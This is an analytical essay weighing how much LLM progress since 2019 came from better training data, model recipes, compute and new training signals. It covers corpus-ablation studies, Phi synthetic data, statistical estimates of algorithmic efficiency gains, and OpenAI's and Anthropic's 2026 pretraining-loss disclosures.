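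To calculate the gain from a new corpus, they plotted OLMES scores against compute for the old and new corpora. They took the old corpus's score at a particular budget and found the smallest budget at which the new corpus matched it. The ratio of the first budget to the second is the compute multiplier, which is the same idea as a compute-equivalent gain. They compared model recipes in the same way.

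At 10^19 operations, the corpora of 2025 had a multiplier of 12.0 over those of 2019, and the model recipes had a multiplier of 3.7. Training on the new corpus therefore took about 8 × 10^17 operations to match the old corpus at 10^19, and training with the new recipe took about 2.7 × 10^18 to match the old recipe. The data multiplier was 3.2 times the model multiplier.

These multipliers are quite uncertain. Patel and Han estimate annual gains of 1.45× to 1.57× for data and 1.19× to 1.29× for models, with each range covering one standard deviation. The ranges are well separated, but they leave out some of the uncertainty about the recipes. Patel and Han mainly tuned the peak learning rate, and a recipe whose other settings are slightly wrong will look less valuable than it is.

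The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, a corpus with medical papers, patents, court opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText. Much of the Pile's material probably helps little with the everyday English questions in OLMES, but it might help a lot on a programming test. GPT-NeoX's recipe scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, even though it gave a lower loss on another corpus. Patel and Han had to extrapolate to get multipliers for the Pile and GPT-NeoX.

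### Do the two gains add up?

If the gains were independent, changing both the corpus and the recipe would give a multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, which comes to only about 15× over six years. Gundlach and colleagues also found that combined improvements gave a much smaller gain than the product of the separate ones.

But Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. They base this on the OLMES scores of all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at about 3 × 10^18 operations. They fitted the formula

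score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus,

which explained 88% of the variance in the scores. In other words, a better corpus usually raised the score by a similar amount whichever recipe they used it with.

The two findings are compatible. Separate improvements in the score translate into separate multipliers only if each doubling of compute raises the score by the same amount, and on benchmarks it often doesn't. The 88% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the formula has 13 adjustable numbers for 49 scores and would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were random. Patel and Han trained only one model for each combination, so they can't tell how much of the remaining 12% is noise and how much comes from recipes and corpora that suit each other unusually well or badly.

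### What small models leave out

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable. As models and training runs grow, training can become unstable and chips can run out of memory, and many changes to the model solved these problems. OLMo 2's extra normalisation steps, for instance, may do little for a small model but keep a large one stable. An experiment that stops at 10^19 operations shows almost no benefit from such changes. Counting operations also misses the benefit of FlashAttention, which saves time by making better use of a chip's memory when computing attention.

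Data improvements, on the other hand, may matter less at larger scales. A small model can't store much, so poor text takes up capacity it needs for better text. A large model has more room and may be able to learn from mediocre text without losing anything important. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a laboratory with a large budget would have to train on it many times over. By 2023, notable models were trained with more than a thousand times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs, so the ratio of 3.2 may not apply to them.

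*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence at scales closer to this, though only about data, because it fixed the model recipe and varied the corpus. The team collected 240 trillion tokens of web text from which researchers can select a training set. They trained a standard transformer on each set and tested it on up to 53 tasks. Their 416 experiments trained models with between 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using from 2 × 10^19 to about 10^22 operations each.

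Better software for extracting text from web pages raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's score on 22 of the tasks from 20.7 to 24.1, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The team then compared ways of choosing the best pages. Keeping pages that many others link to, which search engines would consider important, made the model slightly worse. The best method was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words.

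The classifier learned from about 200,000 examples of good text and as many ordinary web pages, and the team kept the 10% of pages it rated highest. The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. The 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 when the examples were instructions and answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, compared with 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing text.

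The team then did a larger training run on 2.6 trillion tokens, including some added mathematics and code. The model scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 66.2% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had used 6.6 times as much compute. Because the recipes also differed, this comparison doesn't measure the effect of data alone. The team made a cleaner comparison by training two models with the same recipe on 280 billion tokens each. The model trained on the new corpus scored 48.9 on the 22 tasks, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, an earlier collection of educational web pages, scored 41.9.

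The team also checked whether small experiments can identify the best corpora for larger models. Across ten methods of selecting text, scores from the smallest models correlated at 0.84 with scores from the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and scores from the 2.8-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.98. This makes it less likely that Patel and Han's preference for the newer corpora holds only for small models. But a corpus's lead can shrink as models grow, even if it remains the best at every scale.

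Both studies may also favour text that resembles the tests. Li and colleagues' best classifier selects text in question-and-answer form, which many benchmarks also use. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result, since MMLU accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.7% when the team removed the overlaps it had detected. But practice with the format could still raise scores. The models were weaker at mathematics and programming, and the team had too little compute to study how much results vary between repeated runs.

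### Why architecture studies reach a different answer

Patel and Han credit data with most of the gain since 2019, while Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the gains they counted to the move from the LSTM to the transformer. Much of this disagreement comes from the different starting dates. Patel and Han's experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest architectural improvement. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gap of up to 29× between an LSTM and a modern transformer, which is larger than the whole gain from data between 2019 and 2025.

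The two studies largely agree about the years after the transformer arrived. Gundlach and colleagues found that several later changes to the transformer together gave a gain of only 1.33× in tiny models. Patel and Han's figure of 3.7× is higher, but it covers more changes and larger models. Their experiment also leaves out the gain from the Chinchilla rebalancing, because they chose the best model size for every recipe.

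The studies also measured different things, since Gundlach and colleagues compared losses on a single corpus. For the effect of data, they cite Li and colleagues, who claim a tenfold efficiency gain for their new corpus. Most of the older web corpora in Li and colleagues' study were within a factor of three of one another, so much of the progress in data may be recent.

Results also depend on whether a study measures loss or benchmark scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the relation between the two depends mostly on the corpus, so a better corpus can raise benchmark scores even when loss on general text stays the same. A better architecture helps mainly by lowering the loss. Benchmark studies will therefore tend to give data more credit than loss studies do, and neither is wrong, because they measure different things.

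The studies also differ in scale. Gundlach and colleagues' largest estimates are for about 10^22 operations, while Patel and Han's are for 10^19. Neither study shows how the gain from data would change between those scales. If the gain from data stayed at 12× while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing, whether data or architecture mattered more would depend on the size of the model as well as the starting date.

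An informal estimate from before Patel and Han's experiment also gives data a modest lead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) tentatively divides nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2 into factors of 8 for better data, 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for software that uses the chips more efficiently. These are rough guesses that happen to multiply to 600, so they are much weaker evidence than an experiment.

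### Better text and the same signal

Patel and Han's result supports the view that data mattered more than changes to the transformer after 2019, but not the claim that progress needs new kinds of training signal. In all 49 combinations, the models learned by predicting the next word of existing text, and most of the corpora were selections from the same crawl of the web. The twelvefold gain shows that researchers could still get much more from a signal they had used for years.

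Like any filter, UltraFineWeb's only selects the text a model is trained on. It doesn't add a signal of its own, even though its classifier learned from how text affected other models.

A direct test of the signal thesis would add training with verifiers as a third factor in the experiment. For every combination of recipe and corpus, researchers could train a copy of the model further with verifiers, then compare the gain with those from better recipes and corpora. Patel and Han note that much of the progress of the previous two years came from reinforcement learning, which their experiment leaves out. GPT-1's ablation is closer to such a test because it removed next-word prediction altogether, which lowered performance more than switching to an LSTM did.

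### Synthetic text and the Phi models

Synthetic data make it harder to distinguish better text from new signals. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to improve small models mainly through such data. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described phi-1, a conventional transformer that writes short Python functions. They had GPT-4 rate the educational value of about 100,000 pieces of code, then trained a classifier on the ratings to filter the rest of the code. They also had GPT-3.5 write programming textbooks.

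They tested the effect of each step with a 350-million-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Training text | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% |
| Filtered code | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and synthetic textbooks | 20.1% |

The model trained on filtered code did better even though it had fewer than half as many training steps. The textbooks then added only four more solved problems, which is too few to show much. GPT-3.5 also wrote under 180 million tokens of exercises, and these produced a larger gain. Further training on them raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder, a model 12 times its size. But each exercise asked the model to complete a function from a description, as HumanEval does, so some of the gain may have come from practising the format.

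Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to test synthetic text. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rephrase web pages and write textbooks. Models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text, and models trained only on textbooks did notably worse. But models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, when data was plentiful.

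These results don't refute the claims about Phi. Kang and colleagues measured loss on text written by people and left out mathematics and code, the subjects where synthetic textbooks should help most. They also started from unfiltered web text, so rephrasing might help less with a well-filtered corpus. The speed-up doesn't count the compute used to write the synthetic text or train the model that wrote it. Epoch AI notes that the usual way of counting compute also leaves this out, which makes distillation and synthetic data look more efficient than they are.

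Phi-4, a later model with 14 billion parameters, relied much more on synthetic data. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, say that its architecture barely differed from phi-3's and credit the improvement to data, the order of training and the stages after pretraining. They think synthetic text can be easier to learn from because each step follows from the ones before it. When a person writes the answer to a mathematics problem before the reasoning, a model trained on that text has to predict the answer before it has seen any of the reasoning.

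Synthetic data improved phi-4's reasoning far more than its knowledge of facts. After pretraining, phi-4 scored 8.9 points higher than phi-3 on a test of competition mathematics, but 0.7 points lower on a trivia test. The finished phi-4 scored 80.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 74.6% for its teacher, GPT-4o, so it did more than copy GPT-4o's answers. It also did well in a mathematics contest held after the team had collected its training data, which makes leaked problems an unlikely explanation. But on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4.

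Some of phi-4's data also provided a different kind of training signal. Abdin and colleagues ran and tested the synthetic code, so a verifier helped determine which text was used. For questions without reliable answers, they had a model answer several times and used the most common answer. This is a weaker check, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. The checked code went into the same mixture as rewritten web pages and books, and phi-4 learned from all of it by predicting the next word. We therefore can't tell from its scores how much of the improvement came from the verifier and how much from clearer text.

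## Statistical estimates of what made training more efficient

Patel and Han trained every model in their experiment themselves, which let them control the comparison but limited them to small models. Other researchers use records of models, including some of the largest, that companies and universities have trained. For each model, they look up the release date, the training compute and some measure of performance. They use these to estimate how much less compute later models needed to perform as well as earlier ones.

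Epoch AI describes two ways of estimating gains in training efficiency. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a trend line to the compute they used. The other is to fit a formula that relates performance to compute and time, using all the models.

### Progress in predicting text

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used about 230 models from between 2012 and 2023, with each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their formula adapts Chinchilla's by letting the same parameters and text go further each year:

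L = (A/N^α) e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) e^(−b(Y − Y₀)),

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The constants a and b set how fast each term shrinks over time if N and D stay the same.

In the final version of the paper, b is 0.038 and β is 0.030. Their ratio is 1.27, so a given amount of text becomes worth e^1.27, or about 3.6, times as much each year. The value of a is almost zero, so parameters became almost no more effective. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Other versions of the formula gave a median halving time of 7.5 months. Their headline figure of roughly eight months is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 3× a year.

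The efficiency gain compounds to about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warn that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×. They also estimate that compute grew about a million-fold over those years, so it accounts for a little under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

One variant of Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that transformers lower loss by a fixed percentage. In that variant, the transformer accounts for a 9.6× efficiency gain (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×), or about 23% of the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a far larger figure because they let the transformer's advantage grow with compute. If it does grow, the time trend in Ho and colleagues' formula may include some of the transformer's benefit.

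The formula has one trend for parameters and another for text, but the split between them is too unstable to reliably separate better architectures from better data. For the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, the first version of the paper credited 17% to more efficient use of data and 2% to more efficient use of parameters. The final version credited 24% to data and dropped parameter efficiency from the table because it was almost always zero. Neither trend is statistically significant alone, though the two combined are. According to Epoch AI, small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the gain to parameters instead.

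Gains in "data efficiency" in this sense can come from an architecture that learns more from each sentence or from a corpus with more useful sentences, since both reduce the amount of text needed. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a corpus of fixed size cut a model's loss on Wikipedia from 2.11 to 1.72. Under their formula, a drop of that size would count as nearly four years of algorithmic progress, even though the architecture hadn't changed.

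### Later estimates from benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia misses most of what a model learns after pretraining, so later studies use benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. If a model has capability m and a benchmark has difficulty d, the predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − d))),

where s sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the formula can also compare models that have no test in common. To separate compute from software, the researchers estimated how much capability rises with compute within a few families of similar models. They counted any further improvement over time as software progress. That step relied on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

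In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the simpler method of fitting lines, one for each of 12 levels of performance on an index of ten benchmarks. The median gain was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×. Epoch AI lists these estimates alongside one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker.

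| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Formula for loss | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval) |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines at fixed scores | 16× median, 20× overall guess | 2× to 200× (80% interval for the guess) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute trend within model families | 6× | 2× to 50× (95% intervals across families) |
| Same study | Ordinary regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95% interval) |
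| Same study | Lines at fixed scores | 10× | 2× to 400× (spread of estimates) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95% interval) |

The first interval is wider than in the original paper because it uses updated data. Anson Ho, a lead author of both Ho studies, compiled the list for Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho's own best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

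A line fitted to a few models can also produce absurd results. At one level of performance, Scher's method gave a gain of about 30,000× a year. xAI's Grok 3 reached that level first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated one-tenth or so of the compute. Scher acknowledges that training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. The line was still very steep without Grok 3, but the median across levels is less sensitive to such cases.

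Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first. The estimate deliberately includes distillation, because a developer who is catching up can learn from the leader's model.

### When laboratories differ

Most of these estimation methods assume that all developers have equally good techniques and data at any given time. Whitfill objected that this assumption could make an estimate much too high or too low. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the rate that one of Ho's papers found.

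An example shows how the bias can arise. Suppose two laboratories train models in the same year, and the one that uses ten times as much compute scores 10 points higher. If their methods are equally good, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The next year, the best score rises by 16 points after another tenfold increase. That leaves 6 points for better software, equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.6, or about 4.

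Suppose the larger laboratory also had better data, which gave it 4 of its original 10-point lead. Ten times the compute then adds only 6 points, so software contributed 10 points the next year and the true gain is 46×. If the larger laboratory instead had worse methods that cost it 4 points, ten times the compute adds 14 points and the true gain is only 1.4×. The standard method therefore overestimates the effect of compute if better laboratories usually have more of it, and underestimates the effect if some laboratories use compute to make up for weaker methods.

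### Compute and performance at the frontier

A regression can partly answer this objection by estimating a separate effect for each developer. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected the scores for guessing, and converted each corrected score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)).

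Each tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. At equal compute, models from the last part of the period had log-odds 0.69 higher than those from the first part. Progress shared by all developers therefore had the same effect as about a 7.5-fold increase in compute (10^(0.69/0.79)).

Mertens and colleagues then broke down the improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first part, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, while compute rose about 5,000-fold.

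| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
| Factors specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. The team estimates that it accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. This is the strongest statistical support for the view that compute drove progress.

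Still, the result depends on some uncertain inputs. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, so the team used an outside estimate. They repeated the analysis without such estimates and reported that compute was still the main factor. But the parts in the published breakdown of that check add up to 1.2, while the stated total is 2.5, so compute's share is unclear.

The effect of compute also varied with model size. Among the larger half of the main developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, GPT-4.5's extra compute would have added about 1.7 instead of 2.9, and other factors would account for much more of the improvement.

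The regression also does not test the newest training signal, because Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. When they added these models, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor. The regression calculates compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, so it counts more text as more compute.

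Away from the frontier, compute mattered less. Across all 809 models, it explained 32% of the variation in scores, and factors specific to individual models accounted for 47%. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the main developers, and about 8,000-fold with smaller ones included. Microsoft and Nvidia were about equally efficient, and more efficient than the other main developers. Microsoft needed about one-sixtieth of the compute that small developers did. Its Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data, which may explain part of this lead, but the regression can't separate the effect of datasets from that of teacher models, fine-tuning or good engineering.

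### What compute leaves unexplained

In these estimates, software progress is whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. A new architecture, a cleaner corpus, distillation and a verifier would all appear in the records as a higher score for the same compute, so a gain of 3× or 20× a year is consistent with either training signals or architecture having driven progress.

Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. But only the newer model reasoned at length before answering, so the tenfold reduction in training compute includes the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers, as well as any improvements in architecture and pretraining data.

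The benchmark estimates are mostly higher than the 2024 estimate from loss. Post-training may explain the difference, but the studies also cover different years and use different methods, and their intervals overlap.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes tries to divide the unexplained part into categories. Byrnes has never trained a language model and offers the figures as rough guesses. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, have made training less than 10× more efficient since 2018. This figure combines 2× to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for several smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2× for everything they left out. Byrnes gives no figure for methods that let models handle longer passages, though they are probably very important.

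Another category is software that makes better use of particular chips. It might speed up a crude first version 20-fold, but it can't keep producing such gains, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. Much of this work also only prevents losses. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the chips spend longer exchanging data. If its engineers restore the 60%, training becomes 1.5 times faster. Counting this as software progress and also counting all the new chips as extra compute would count the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflates the estimate of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

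Byrnes's data category covers cleaner text, experts' writing and distillation. Byrnes puts human feedback and verifiers in a separate category and doesn't try to express those changes as efficiency gains, so the accounting gives no figure for the new kinds of signal that matter most to the signal thesis. One reader objected that a small model trained with verifiers can match a larger one trained without them, which is a measurable efficiency gain. The reader also pointed out that verifiable problems are useless without an algorithm that can learn from them, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the problems and the algorithm.

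### The nanochat check

Byrnes tested the categories on the 600-fold drop in training cost from GPT-2 to nanochat. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000 in total. Training nanochat costs $73 for three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

| Part of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | Calculated from a measured industry trend of 30% a year over seven years |
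| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Guess |
| Software that uses the chips better | 2.5× | Guess |
| Better data | 8× | Guess |
| Total | 600× | Calculated from the two training costs |

Byrnes chose the guesses to fit the total, and they would fit equally well if the data figure were doubled and the algorithm figure halved. The data guess has a plausible basis, because nanochat is trained on FineWeb-Edu, which suits the tests much better than GPT-2's corpus did. Patel and Han later measured gains of 12× from corpora and 3.7× from model recipes over a similar period, fairly close to Byrnes's 8× and 5×.

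Even the hardware factor is uncertain, because it comes from a general trend rather than a comparison of these two chips. The training costs imply that the price per chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3, a factor of 2.6. For the hardware factor to be 6×, an H100 would have to be only about 2.3 times as fast as GPT-2's chips. If it is faster than that, hardware accounts for more of the improvement, and the other three factors must be smaller. Byrnes also notes that newer chips suit transformers better in ways that the trend may not capture.

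### The data a decisive estimate would need

A better estimate would need a fuller record of the compute used for each model, including post-training, synthetic data and any teacher models. It would also need data on the compute used per answer, so that researchers could compare reasoning models fairly with older ones.

Even better records couldn't show what would have happened if a developer had kept its old methods and only increased compute. That would require training a model at modern scale with an old recipe and an old corpus, then changing the architecture, the corpus and the training signal separately and in combination. The experiment would have to be repeated at several compute budgets, because some gains grow with scale, and it would need test problems written after the training data was collected. Companies that train frontier models probably have some of these results, since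 they need to know which changes are worth paying for.

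## What laboratories' loss records and capability trends show

Outside researchers usually lack access to laboratories' internal records, but OpenAI published a small part of its own in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. Comparing the losses with scores on capability tests helps to show when models improved because they predicted text better and when they improved for other reasons.

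### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and that model began to produce groundbreaking results. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the mathematics model 47%.

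Much of any program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated names, so most of the improvement has to come from the harder tokens. Even the small fall of 0.15 from GPT-4 to the mathematics model could have come from making 5% of the tokens 20 times more probable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then fell substantially from GPT-5.3 onwards. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

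### Rising ability at a nearly constant loss

Jared Kaplan, first author of OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), comparing losses with a measure of general capability. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The table adds OpenAI's figures for two earlier models and scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 150.

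| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Epoch's index | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.99 | 118.6 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 125.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.3 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.3 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.2 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 146.8 | 149 |

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and the index rose by about 7 points. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the index rose by about 26 points, to 152.0, with little change in loss. Epoch's estimates for older models are uncertain, but GPT-4's range of 115 to 133 is well below GPT-5.2's 149 to 157.

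The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 is the most useful for the signal thesis. All three had about the same loss, but the two reasoning models scored 14 and 18 points higher on Epoch's index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Their similar losses also support Toby Ord's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much the same base model as its predecessor.

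Pretraining can change without changing the loss. A laboratory can reach the same loss with a smaller model, so that long answers and reinforcement learning take less compute. It can also improve a model's knowledge of mathematics or science without making it much better at predicting OpenAI's code. The published loss figures describe models before reinforcement learning, so they would stay flat even if that stage had done nothing. The evidence for post-training is that scores rose so much while loss hardly moved, together with experiments like DeepSeek's, which used the same base model.

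The flat stretch may also hide some progress, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 900. If two models predict the whole file equally well, each with a total loss of 900, the older model's average loss is 0.90 per token and the newer one's is 1.00. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI might not have corrected for this. If it didn't, and the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o predicts the code better than its loss suggests. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 would be unaffected if they share a tokenizer.

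### The fall in 2026

METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's loss record, which covers 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This calculation excludes an unreleased internal model. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

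Even a constant rate of improvement would have been impressive, because under power laws like those Gundlach and colleagues fitted, steady growth in compute reduces loss by less and less.

A new kind of training signal can't easily explain the acceleration, since the models were still learning to predict the next token. More compute, a better model recipe and a better corpus are more direct explanations. Verifiers may still have contributed indirectly. If OpenAI added model-written code checked by test suites to its corpus, as Microsoft did for phi-4, information from the verifiers would have entered pretraining as ordinary text. Pachocki acknowledges that algorithmic progress can blur the boundary between training stages.

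OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The people making this claim know what the company changed, but "research" could mean architecture, optimizers or data. The post doesn't include training compute, parameter counts, corpus sizes or a description of any model's architecture. It also has no ablations, such as a 2026 model trained on a 2024 corpus.

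The size of the improvement is uncertain too, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. If it is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the reducible loss. If it is 0.30, the same fall removed only about a quarter. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers on web text, the compute-equivalent gain would be about 1,200× in the first case and 21× in the second. Large models trained on code may have a different exponent, so neither figure is an estimate of what OpenAI achieved. But the gap between them shows why we can't determine from the loss record alone whether larger computers would have been enough.

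Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and that many used far less. Very large training runs don't account for every recent improvement, at least at Anthropic.

### Whether the fall is real

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A few long or repetitive files could therefore have a large effect on the average. All the models are tested on the same files, so some of the error cancels out when we compare them, but a model that happens to be good at an unusual kind of file would still look better than it is.

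The choice of code is a bigger problem. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the graph because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general ability. The same problem could affect later models to a lesser degree. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its corpus in 2026, loss on its codebase would fall by more than loss on history books or medical papers. If AI models wrote some of the test code, later models trained on similar AI-written code might predict it better. OpenAI hasn't published losses on other kinds of text that would test either possibility.

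With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are directly comparable because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer. The result makes it less likely that OpenAI's low losses come from a peculiarity of its own training data, unless Microsoft trained on similar code. To compare models with different tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text instead of the number of tokens.

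Anthropic's loss curve is another partial check, because it uses different text. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, so the acceleration probably isn't just an artefact of OpenAI's test set. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been relatively flat. The long pause in pretraining progress before 2026 therefore seems to have been mainly OpenAI's, and we shouldn't assume that every laboratory relied as heavily on post-training in those years as OpenAI did.

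### Creating ability and eliciting it

Pachocki argues that a model gets its abilities from pretraining, for which a company builds a large computer. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then elicit those abilities. He argues that GPT-4 could already productively use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and that this motivated the later work on reasoning models. He also attributes the mathematics and cybersecurity capabilities that appeared once loss fell below 0.8 to better prediction.

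The mathematics results are good evidence that the base model matters. OpenAI had posed open problems to its models for more than a year, so the breakthrough did not come from trying such problems for the first time. The results also fit DeepSeek's finding that reinforcement learning barely helped its weaker models. But Mowshowitz objects that the fall in loss may not have caused the jump in mathematical ability, because many things improve at once. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also changed its reinforcement learning or allowed longer reasoning when it upgraded the base model. A cleaner test would give an older base model the same later training and amount of reasoning as the new one.

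Loss is also a poor predictor of which abilities will appear. Pachocki says it wasn't clear in advance that these capabilities would emerge at these losses. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Almost any impressive new ability could therefore seem to confirm his forecast, though a model that reached 0.68 with few new abilities would count against it.

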